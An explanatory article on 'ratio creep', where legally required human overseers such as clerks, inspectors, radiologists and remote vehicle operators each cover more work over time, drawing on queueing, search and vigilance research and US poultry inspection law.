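# Ratio creep: when required human overseers each supervise more and more

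## What ratio creep is and how to measure it

Ratio creep occurs when each required human overseer covers more work over time while the requirement for an overseer stays in force. In an invented example, a city's building law says that no permit takes effect until a clerk has examined and signed the file. When the law is new, the clerk handles 40 files in an eight-hour day, which allows twelve minutes for each. Some years later, the office has moved to electronic forms, applications have multiplied, and the same clerk handles 400 files a day, with 72 seconds for each. The law has not changed, and an auditor who looks for signatures will still find one on every file.

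The same thing can happen wherever the law requires a person to oversee work that affects the public: on slaughter lines, in pharmacies and operating rooms, in laboratories that read cancer tests, in control towers, and now in offices where people monitor driverless cars remotely. The *overseer* is the person required by a law, licence or payment rule to inspect, verify, direct or monitor the work. The *supervision ratio* is the number of items, patients, workers or machines per overseer, at one moment or per hour; the clerk's went from 5 files an hour to 50. *Attention per item* is the overseer's available working time divided by the number of items, so it shrinks as the ratio grows.

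A related management term is "span of control", the number of people who report to one manager. Gallup puts the US average at 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 a year before. A company can save money by abolishing some management posts, but it cannot abolish overseers whom the law requires, so it faces pressure to have each one supervise more.

*Nominal oversight* meets the rule on paper but has little chance of changing an outcome. Ratio creep can lead to it, but doesn't always. A clerk with 72 seconds may still notice a missing fire exit if the form shows it on the first page. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) ask whether a process can produce its output without the human. They call a mandatory sign-off a "gate", however routine it has become, because nothing takes effect until the person signs. But that person may still lack the capacity, information or authority needed for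 effective oversight, so the paper record cannot show whether the oversight is nominal. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) takes a harsher view. It argues that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, and that policies which assume they can create a false sense of security. If that is right, some oversight is nominal at any ratio, and counting files will not reveal it.

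### Four kinds of rule

How far a ratio can creep depends on what the rule counts. Some rules require only that a qualified person be present. US nursing homes are again under such a rule after regulators dropped a stricter standard. According to the American Hospital Association, they must use a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day, seven days a week. That minimum comes to eight minutes a day per resident in a home of 60 and four in a home of 120. Both homes comply because the rule doesn't limit the number of residents.

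The stricter standard would have required 0.55 hours (33 minutes) of registered-nurse time per resident per day, within a total of 3.48 hours of nursing care, according to the Federal Register (2025). This would have set a legal minimum for attention per item, so doubling a home's residents would have doubled the nursing hours it had to provide. Congress blocked enforcement until September 30, 2034, and the regulator then repealed the minimums.

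Other rules require a person to approve or examine each item. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspection in official establishments*, government inspectors must inspect the carcass of each bird that a poultry plant processes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Post Mortem Inspection; Disposition of Carcasses and Parts* applies this duty to six inspection systems, including the New Line Speed Inspection System. The duty is the same at any line speed, so any limit on speed has to come from a separate provision. An approval rule does limit output in one respect, because work cannot go out without approval. If volume grows, the organisation must hire more overseers, let a backlog build, or shorten each check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on technology and law, treats shorter checks as the predictable result. It describes item-by-item approval as the strongest form of control,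 but one that "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput".

Presence rules and approval rules are both *headcount mandates*. They require a qualified person to be present or to sign, but don't limit how much that person covers. A *workload cap* sets that limit and comes in two forms.

A simultaneous cap limits how many things a person may cover at once. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions for payment*, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays for an anesthesiologist's "medical direction" of at most four concurrent cases. The physician must examine each patient beforehand and personally take part in the most demanding stages. The cap does not forbid a fifth case, but it changes the payment category. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a Medicare contractor, classes work on more than four concurrent cases as "medical supervision".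 *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites the US federal rule that a remote pilot may fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

A cap on how many cases a physician directs at once does not limit how many they direct in a day. An anesthesiologist who directs four rooms through an eight-hour day of two-hour operations sees 16 patients, ignoring the gaps between cases. With half-hour procedures, the total is 64 patients, each with an examination beforehand, though the physician still never directs more than four cases at once.

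A daily cap closes that gap. The Code of Federal Regulations allows one person to examine at most 100 cytology slides (the cell samples used in Pap tests) in any 24 hours, across all the laboratories where that person works. The 100 slides must be spread over at least eight hours, with a proportional limit for shorter days, which guarantees an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Without the eight-hour minimum, a screener could legally examine all 100 in a few hours. The regulation also forbids laboratories to use the maximum as a performance target, which suggests its drafters expected some to try. Workloads can still vary under the cap because slides differ in difficulty and somebody has to decide what counts as one slide. Certain thinly covered preparations, for example, count as half. A laboratory can also increase its total output without limit, but only by employing more people,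 which leaves the ratio unchanged.

### Serial checking and parallel monitoring

A ratio of fifty to one means something different when a person examines fifty files in turn than when a person watches fifty vehicles at once.

In serial checking, items such as files, prescriptions and slides reach the overseer one after another, so the time each one needs is what matters. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items in a period, L is the reviewer time one item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose a clerk has 480 minutes to review permit files that need ten minutes each. Forty files take 400 minutes. Four hundred would take 4,000, and the clerk has only 12 percent of that, so either most files go unread or each is only partly read. Naito counts oversight as nominal once the load persistently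 exceeds capacity, so a single bad week does not qualify. Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but it is still useful because anyone who defends a ratio with it has to state how long a proper check takes.

In parallel monitoring many things run at once, mostly without help, and the danger is that two of them need help together. Take a remote operator who watches ten driverless vehicles. Each needs attention once an hour on average, for three minutes. By the arithmetic of serial checking there is ample slack: the operator has six minutes an hour for each vehicle and needs three. But the requests arrive at random. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, use a standard formula from queueing theory for the share of vehicles that need an operator and find none free:

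P = (aᵏ / k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Here, k is the number of operators, and a is the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the average time each one takes. For the ten vehicles, a is 10 × 3/60, or 0.5. With one operator, P is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, so a third of the requests arrive while the operator is busy, even though the operator is idle two-thirds of the time.

The formula counts a request as lost if no overseer is free. This is too pessimistic for a stopped car that can wait, but right for a car about to join a motorway. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), an earlier paper from the same line of work, notes that a merging car needs help immediately, so a queue is no use.

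Pooling operators greatly reduces the share of unanswered requests, even when the supervision ratio stays at ten vehicles per operator. The share falls from 33 to 20 percent when two operators share twenty vehicles, and to below 2 percent when ten share a hundred. For parallel monitoring, then, the ratio is hard to interpret unless one also knows how often the machines need help, for how long, and whether operators can cover for one another.

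Averages also hide how many supervisors are needed at peak times. Hickert and colleagues reconstructed a day of traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties and counted the merges that would have needed a remote supervisor. In Los Angeles County, with a quarter of vehicles automated and cooperating with each other, the average was 7 supervisors and the peak was 25. Giving each automated vehicle its own supervisor would have taken 5,067 people at the peak. A ratio of about 200 vehicles to one supervisor therefore looked workable, assuming that vehicles need watching only at merges where a collision is physically possible and that people can switch from one to the next with no breaks or pauses. The second assumption is doubtful. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that the time an operator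 needs to regain awareness of a situation cut modelled capacity by 36 percent, even in a highly automated system where the operator handled only exceptions.

In robotics, Crandall (2009) defines *neglect time* as how long a vehicle performs acceptably with no attention, and *interaction time* as how long an operator needs to restore it. Together they give an estimate of *fan-out*, the maximum number of vehicles one person can control effectively. A vehicle that runs for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention gives a fan-out of twenty, provided no two vehicles need attention at once. Whether twenty is acceptable depends partly on policy. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, reports that operators could handle several requests at once within limits and were more satisfied with two than with one. According to the study, the limit depends on how long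 a vehicle can go neglected and how many missed requests an organisation will accept.

The overseer's role also affects how visible overload is from outside. When an approval clerk falls behind, files pile up and applicants complain. Baum and Laux use the term "switch" for an overseer who can intervene but whose consent the process does not need. A switch may fall behind with no visible effect, because the process continues by default. German law on driverless vehicles calls such an overseer the "technical supervisor". *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) explains that this must be a natural person, who generally need not monitor the vehicle continuously and acts when it requests support.

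### How jobs can fall while the mandate stands

The number of overseers employed equals the total volume of work divided by the volume each overseer handles. A mandate that a human review every item therefore protects the job's existence but not the number of people who hold it. The figures below are invented and assume an eight-hour day.

| | Items per day | Items per overseer | Overseers employed | Minutes per item |
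|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 9.6 |
| Volume doubles, ratio unchanged | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 9.6 |
| Volume and ratio both double | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Volume doubles, ratio quadruples | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 2.4 |

In the last row, output has doubled and half the jobs are gone, though a human still signed every item. Employment falls whenever the ratio grows faster than the volume.

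US air traffic control is a milder real case, in which nobody seems to have set out to raise the ratio. According to *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Federal Aviation Administration had 14,007 controllers at the end of fiscal year 2015 and 13,164 ten years later. Flights rose from 28.1 million in 2015 to 30.8 million in 2024. That is roughly 2,000 flights a year per controller at the start and 2,340 at the end, a rise of about a sixth. These figures are rough because the end years do not match, the headcount includes trainees, and several controllers handle each flight. They also don't show how many aircraft a controller handles at one moment. GAO attributes the shortage to budget lapses, a hiring freeze and the pandemic, which disrupted hiring and training that can take two to six years.

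Volume can also jump faster than anyone could hire. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and that trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the load on reviewers compounds while their number grows by a fixed amount each year, the load eventually exceeds what they can handle, however much slack they had at the start. At 30 percent growth a year, doubling the staff once delays this by only 2.6 years. This applies to institutions that must accept whatever the public submits, but a hospital that controls its own caseload can keep pace.

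### When a higher ratio does no harm

An overseer can cover more with no loss if a tool removes work from each check, so a rising ratio does not prove that oversight has worsened. Breast screening provides good evidence of this. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. Two radiologists read every mammogram in standard screening, while in the AI-supported procedure, AI sorted the examinations into those for one reader and those for two, and helped the readers spot cancers. AI-supported screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support.

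The procedure also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The same staff could cover almost 1.8 times as many women without spending less time on each reading. Better automation can similarly let one operator monitor more vehicles at once without more work. An operator with twenty vehicles that each need help every two hours has the same workload as one with ten that each need it hourly.

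A careless check and an efficient one both take less time, so a log of minutes per item does not show which one took place. Naito argues that when machines make few errors, people put less effort into judging the output, largely because they check less. To detect this, one has to compare the time available with the time a proper check now needs. Someone who does not gain from a low estimate should measure the time needed.

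Cytology has come fairly close to that. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first device that helps screen slides in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, and a rival product later received a limit of 170. Slides that a person must still examine in full stay under the old limit of 100.

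## How speed and volume change what inspectors catch

Inspectors who work faster usually miss more defects. Drury's *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies of inspection work, with similar results across products. Because the results are consistent, engineers can use a general model to set inspection speeds and staffing. Under the same model, inspection can get much worse while the inspector's performance seems to improve.

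### The search model

When people look for a flaw, their eyes rest on one spot for about a third of a second, take in a small area around it, and jump to another. The model assumes that these glances land at random, sometimes on places the inspector has already looked at. Suppose each glance has a one-in-six chance of landing on the defect. The chance that the inspector has still not seen it is 5/6 after one glance and 25/36 after two, and it shrinks by a sixth with every further glance. With many short glances the result comes close to a smooth curve:

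P = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here, P is the chance of finding a defect that is present, and t is the viewing time. The time scale of the search, τ, is roughly the length of a glance divided by the chance that one glance succeeds. It is about two seconds in this case and would be longer for a larger object or a fainter flaw.

Now suppose that one item in a hundred is defective and that items reach the inspector without a pause.

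| Seconds per item | Items per hour | Defects per hour | Share caught | Caught per hour | Missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 900 | 9 | 86% | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 18 | 63% | 11 | 7 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 36 | 39% | 14 | 22 |

As the line speeds up, the number of defects caught nearly doubles, which a manager may well take as good performance, but the number missed rises about eighteenfold. This inspector can never catch more than 18 defects an hour, however fast the line runs, while the number missed has no such limit. The manager can discover the problem only by finding out how many defects there were to begin with, which a tally of rejected items doesn't show.

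The model also explains why the first increases in speed can seem harmless. Each halving of viewing time turns the *miss rate*, the share of real defects the inspector fails to catch, into its square root. An inspector who misses 1 percent of defects at a leisurely pace will miss 10 percent at double speed and 32 percent at four times the speed.

Real searches fit the curve fairly well, with adjustments. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, 28 people looked for targets in large images, over 672 trials. An exponential curve fitted their search times closely (R² = 0.946), but the fitted equation implies almost no finds in the first 53 seconds, followed by a time scale of about three minutes. Random search is also a pessimistic assumption. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats it as the lower bound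 on performance and a systematic search, which never covers the same place twice, as the upper bound. Most people presumably fall between the two. On the figures above, a perfectly systematic inspector would catch half the defects at one second per item and all of them at two.

How fast should an inspector work, then? *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. With a single type of defect, and ignoring false alarms, the cheapest viewing time is

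t = τ × ln(qM ÷ cτ)

where q is the share of items that are defective, M is the cost of missing one, and c is the cost of a second of the inspector's time. Let a second cost one cent. If a missed defect costs $100, the best viewing time is 7.8 seconds, enough to catch 98 percent. If it costs $10, the best time is 3.2 seconds and the inspector catches 80 percent. At $2 the formula gives zero, so inspection isn't worth paying for at all. An employer who bears only a tenth of the harm from a miss will therefore choose a much faster pace than the public would, without any mistake in the arithmetic.

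All this applies when an employer raises the speed and changes nothing else. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* points out that some changes to a whole system improve both quality and throughput. For instance, if better lighting halved τ, the line could run twice as fast with the same miss rate.

### Sensitivity and threshold

An inspector who looks at the right spot must still decide whether the mark there is a defect. *Signal detection theory* describes that decision. Each item gives the inspector some strength of evidence that something is wrong. Defective items give more on average, but some sound items look worse than some defective ones. The inspector reports every item whose evidence exceeds some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for defective items and for sound ones, measured in standard deviations.

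Suppose d′ is 2 and the threshold lies midway between the groups. The inspector then catches 84 percent of defects and wrongly rejects 16 percent of sound items. If detection later falls to 50 percent, the inspector may have become more reluctant to report, which moves the threshold up by one standard deviation and cuts false alarms to about 2 percent. Or the inspector may have become worse at telling good items from bad, which lowers d′ to 1 but can leave false alarms at 16 percent. The detection rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations, a problem that *Beyond detection rate* finds throughout research on sustained attention.

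Time pressure can lower an inspector's sensitivity or raise the threshold for reporting a problem. A shorter look supplies less evidence, and where a report means stopping a line or writing something up, an inspector in a hurry has a reason to let doubtful cases pass. When fourteen radiologists each read ninety images in batches at different speeds, they made fewer false alarms under pressure, which suggests a higher threshold. Nearly all of them coped with half their original time, though they said they could not keep it up. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* reports a consistent trade-off between speed and accuracy across experiments on shapes, letters and X-ray screening, whether the experimenters set a time limit or only told people to hurry.

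### Long watches

The discussion so far applies to an inspector who is equally alert all day. During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the faint marks of German submarines. They missed more submarines as a watch went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

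Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, asked people to watch a pointer move round in regular steps and respond to its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In later studies, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

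When items to inspect arrive faster, people detect fewer of the real signals, respond to them more slowly and tend to show a steeper decline in performance. The same chapter cites experiments that found worse performance at higher rates even when signals made up a constant fraction of the items, so the effect isn't only due to signals making up a smaller share of a faster stream.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of experiments and find that observers commonly raise their threshold for reporting a signal over time. A fall in sensitivity is harder to establish. A meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found one in most of them, but critics reply that false alarms are often already too close to zero to fall further, so a higher threshold can look like lost sensitivity. People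 may also stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured decline is an artefact but deny that all of it is.

The practical findings are less disputed. Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

### Rare defects

An inspector who almost never finds a defect is more likely to miss the next one. The share of items that contain a defect is called *prevalence*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed its effect in 2005 with pictures loosely resembling the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. Observers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did.

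One explanation is that people stop looking sooner after a long run without finding anything. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) notes that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as correct detections, which fits both a higher threshold and a shorter search. If the search is shorter, t in the search model falls even though the line runs no faster.

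In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people who missed rare targets had seen them, but only after pressing the wrong key. They asked twenty young adults to look for tools among other objects in 1,400 pictures each, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Those who could not make corrections missed 10 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 31 percent when only 2 percent did. Those who could make corrections missed 4 percent and 10 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained many errors in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, compared with the under three seconds their subjects took to answer.

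Later evidence from a clinic went against that reassurance. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* recounts that six radiologists later reread all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. Readers missed 30 percent of the cancers in ordinary work and 12 percent of the same cancers in the special session. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, since people in a test session also know they are being tested. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* cautions that the researchers chose the cases for the study, so the 30 percent does not measure the hospital's usual miss rate.

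A rare type of defect can be easy to miss even when defects in general are fairly common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game about airport screening. Players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A game is a weak guide to paid work, but the pattern is a concern for any overseer whose main purpose is to stop a rare disaster among many routine faults.

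### Radiologists at double speed

Radiology is one of the few professions in which researchers have changed the pace of work and counted the errors. In a pilot experiment published in 2015, five hospital radiologists each read twelve CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another twelve of similar difficulty at twice that speed. The number of reports with a major miss rose from 6 of 60 (10 percent) at normal speed to 16 of 60 (about 27 percent) at double speed, and four of the five radiologists did worse.

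The square-root rule would have predicted 32 percent, which is close, but the comparison is loose because these figures count flawed reports, not the share of abnormalities missed. The experiment was also tiny. The radiologists Muroff and Berlin, whose argument appears in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, warn against generalizing from a few people reading a few scans. They also object to the assumption that fast readers are careless. Experienced people may need less time, and a naturally quick radiologist is in a different position from one whose employer has told them to double their pace.

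Studies of ordinary hospital work give less clear results than laboratory experiments. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* includes a comparison in which CT scans with reporting discrepancies had taken 25.8 minutes on average, against 25.0 for scans without them. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports a study in which errors were associated with busier shifts but also with longer reading times. These results don't necessarily contradict the laboratory findings, because difficult scans take longer and are also easier to get wrong, which can hide any harm from haste when researchers compare one scan with another. The link with busy shifts is more informative about ratio creep, though it too may partly reflect which cases arrive on busy days.

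Recent comparisons between shifts don't settle the question either. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), reviewers corrected 25 percent of the emergency reports that 14 junior radiologists wrote by day and 22 percent of those they wrote at night. The difference was not statistically significant, and day and night shifts differ in much more than the number of scans per reader.

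The type of image probably matters a good deal. According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, readers can often interpret a simple X-ray quickly with little loss, but reading complex scans with many images faster commonly does harm. This is consistent with τ being short for a single picture and long for a stack of hundreds. A workload cap that counts both as one "study" would therefore allow very different miss rates.

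### Relying on the machine

Many overseers now check what a machine has already examined or produced, and this changes how they inspect it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), distinguish two effects. *Automation complacency* is too little monitoring of a system that usually works. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. *Automation bias* is giving a machine's advice too much weight. It leads to errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice.

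Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which can also affect teams. Competing tasks are the condition for complacency that matters most to ratio creep, because overseers face more of them when they are given more machines to watch or more paperwork.

Automation also makes the remaining errors rarer, and so harder for a person to catch. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are defective, and an inspector working alone misses 20 percent of the defects. The inspector catches 80 and 20 get through. If a machine first removes 90 of the 100, the inspector sees about one defect per thousand items and, bored or trusting the machine, misses half of them. Only 5 defects now get through, but the inspector also catches only 5, and an employer might reasonably question whether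 the inspector is still needed. If the machine then starts letting through 60 defects instead of 10, an inspector used to finding almost nothing may miss 30 or more of them.

These numbers are invented, and relying on a machine does not necessarily reduce what people catch. It did not in the Swedish screening trial, but the AI there directed radiologists' attention to suspicious places and cases, which differs from having a person approve a finished result.

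### Skill, feedback and second checks

Laboratory subjects are mostly volunteers with an hour's practice, so their errors probably don't carry over unchanged to people who have done a job for years. Skill helps, but it doesn't prevent all misses. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, after which their performance held steady throughout the watch. It declined only in tasks that still required deliberate effort. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that even trained radiologists and airport screeners miss targets more often when targets are rare.

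Screening also differs from a typical vigilance test, in which the signal appears briefly and vanishes. A screening image, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, stays on view until the reader moves on. A reader whose mind has wandered can look again. A carcass on a moving slaughter line is closer to the vigilance test. Results from five sets of radiology readings, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*, only partly support this distinction. The clearest decline in performance came in a session of 100 chest CT scans with limited time for each. Sessions of 27 to 50 mammograms showed no decline, and in the shortest of them readers detected more towards the end.

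Feedback is the most promising remedy, and many overseers get very little of it. A factory may learn of a missed defect when a customer complains, but a reviewer who wrongly approves a file may never hear about it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the misses caused by rarity. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not work, nor did having two people search together. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Planted targets can reduce misses too, but mainly for the kinds of target that are planted, and they also serve as an audit tool. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments, with about forty adults each, in which people picked out the object most similar to the target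 in every picture, whether or not a target was there. This sharply reduced the effect of rarity, perhaps because people could no longer finish early by answering "nothing here".

A second check helps most when the two inspectors miss different defects. If each misses 30 percent independently, both will miss only 9 percent. If they tend to miss the same faint defects, the combined figure could be as high as 30 percent. A second reader with more experience can catch a lot. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants who reviewed 993 overnight scans disagreed with the trainee's report in 14.5 percent of cases, and 5.6 percent involved a discrepancy that could change the patient's treatment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

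But a second check takes time. In the search model, two people who each look for one second have the same combined chance of finding a defect as one person who looks for two. If an employer adds a second checker and halves the time each person spends looking, every file gets two signatures, but the chance of finding a defect stays the same.

### Too little to do

Fewer items per person doesn't always mean fewer errors, because boredom causes misses too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses that came with rare targets. The participants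 worked online and reported their own lapses, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They had no quota and could take as long as they liked over each picture, so more time per item would not obviously have helped them.

Adding work can keep people alert, up to a point. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Other researchers found that raising the mental demands of a task helped only up to a fairly low level, after which performance got worse again. Giving an underworked overseer other tasks also carries a risk, because competing tasks make people complacent about automation.

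## Poultry and pork inspectors and the speed of the slaughter line

The legal duty to inspect every chicken carcass has not changed since the late 1990s, but the time a US government inspector has for each bird has fallen from about 1.7 seconds to as little as 0.34. Most of the drop came from taking inspectors off the line, and the rest from running the line faster. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the branch of the Department of Agriculture that employs the inspectors, was responsible for the change.

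A separate statute imposes a similar duty for pigs and other livestock. The federal appeals ruling in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (D.C. Circuit, 2000) describes the traditional method. Inspectors stand at fixed points along the line and use sight, touch and smell to check the head, internal organs and outside of each carcass for tumours, inflammation, parasites and other signs of disease. Sound carcasses get the department's mark, the plant must hold back doubtful ones for a veterinary decision, and inspectors condemn anything unfit to eat. In poultry plants, according to FLRA papers from a labour dispute in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, a line inspector checks the carcass, heart, liver and intestines for disease, contamination and anything abnormal.

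The older systems tied speed to staffing. For meat, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) set the number of inspectors by the number of carcasses per hour and had inspectors rotate between stations to even out the work. For chickens, the fastest older system was the Streamlined Inspection System, which allowed 35 birds a minute per inspector and up to four inspectors on a line, for a maximum of 140 birds a minute. This capped each inspector's workload, since a plant that wanted to go from 70 birds a minute to 105 needed another inspector. The New Poultry Inspection System of 2014 also allows 140 birds a minute, but with one inspector at the end of the line. Some plants have waivers to run at 175. The speeds below come from FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), and the last column does not account for breaks.

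| | Birds per minute | Inspectors on the line | Seconds per bird | Birds per inspector in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streamlined Inspection System | 140 | 4 | 1.71 | 16,800 |
| New Poultry Inspection System | 140 | 1 | 0.43 | 67,200 |
| New system with a waiver | 175 | 1 | 0.34 | 84,000 |

The largest change in this table came from cutting four inspectors to one at a constant line speed, which reduced the time per bird by three-quarters. The public argument is nearly always about line speed, but raising it from 140 to 175 birds per minute cuts the remaining time by only a fifth, to 0.34 seconds. That is about one glance in the search model. A real inspector can follow a passing bird for longer, but must divide that time between it and its neighbours.

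The inspector's job differs somewhat across the three rows, however. Under the new system, the inspector sees birds that company employees have already sorted, washed and trimmed. FSIS says its speed limits reflect the time an inspector needs to do the required check effectively. By that reasoning, the employees' work must have removed three-quarters of what a proper inspection used to require, or four-fifths at the waiver speed. The main factual question in this dispute is whether it has.

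### Why FSIS took inspectors off the line

The Glickman opinion recounts two complaints FSIS had about traditional inspection in the mid-1990s. The first was that inspectors cannot see, feel or smell Salmonella or dangerous strains of E. coli on a carcass, and these bacteria make people ill. The second was that plants had little reason to find bad carcasses first, since a government inspector would catch them anyway.

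The complaint that visual inspection misses bacteria is hard to dispute. Under the current standard for young chickens, a plant passes if no more than 9.8 percent of its carcass samples test positive for Salmonella over 52 weeks. An inspector could not pick out the contaminated birds by eye at 35 a minute or at 175, and could not see Campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, either. An hour spent on testing, or on checking how a plant prevents contamination, may well protect more people than an hour spent looking at carcasses.

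Visual inspection is still useful. Inspectors can see tumours, signs of blood poisoning and faecal matter, which may carry bacteria they cannot see. The argument for moving effort from visual inspection to other checks holds only if those checks are done and work.

In 1996 FSIS required plants to write and follow their own plans for preventing contamination, a method known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP). The next year it created a pilot programme, the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP), in 20 chicken, five turkey and five hog plants. Under HIMP, and now under the New Poultry Inspection System, company employees remove diseased carcasses and trim defects before the birds reach the government inspector, who stands just before the chiller.

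Other government inspectors work away from the line. They check that the plant follows its written procedures, review its tests for bacteria, and examine samples of ten birds for visible faeces and signs of blood poisoning. They can take their time, unlike the inspector on the line, but each sample is small. A line running at 175 birds a minute processes ten birds in about three and a half seconds.

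FSIS argues that the inspector at the end of the line can work faster because the sorted birds are more likely to pass. This is plausible when the sorters are good, but any defect they miss reaches an inspector who rarely sees one, and people are more likely to miss what they rarely see. The quality of inspection now depends heavily on how many sorters a plant employs and how well it trains them. According to FSIS, plants in the new system considered the number of trained sorters when they chose their line speeds.

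### Two rulings on what counts as inspection

In the first version of the pilot, government inspectors did not examine every carcass. Some watched company employees sort the carcasses, and others took random samples of those that had passed. The inspectors' union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), sued in 1998 with individual inspectors and a consumer group. They asked the courts to require a government inspector to examine each carcass.

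The government replied that an official who watches an employee examine a carcass has inspected that carcass, and that the official would see every carcass. A district judge accepted this argument, but the appeals court rejected it. The appeals court reasoned that an officer can observe troops without inspecting them, because inspection calls for close attention and critical judgement. It said the government might as well call umpires pitchers because they watch the ball so carefully. It held that the officials in the pilot were "inspecting people not carcasses", when the statutes required them to inspect the carcasses.

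FSIS then put inspectors back, though fewer than before. Each poultry line in the pilot got a carcass inspector at its end. Hog plants got inspectors at up to three points to examine the head, the organs and the carcass. The union objected that this still fell short of a close and critical appraisal. The case returned to the D.C. Circuit as *American Federation of Gov. Employees v. Veneman* (2002).

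The revised pilot was a harder case, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it in March 2002 because federal inspectors would personally examine each carcass that left the line. The judges recalled the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a law that forbids vehicles in a park, and noted that a statute can be clear on one question and unclear on another. The statutes clearly required officials to look at carcasses but were much less clear about how thoroughly, and the district court had found that Congress never settled the matter. The key finding for hogs, quoted in a later suit over pork inspection, *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue*, was that officials would inspect all carcasses, heads and organs, "as the statute demands".

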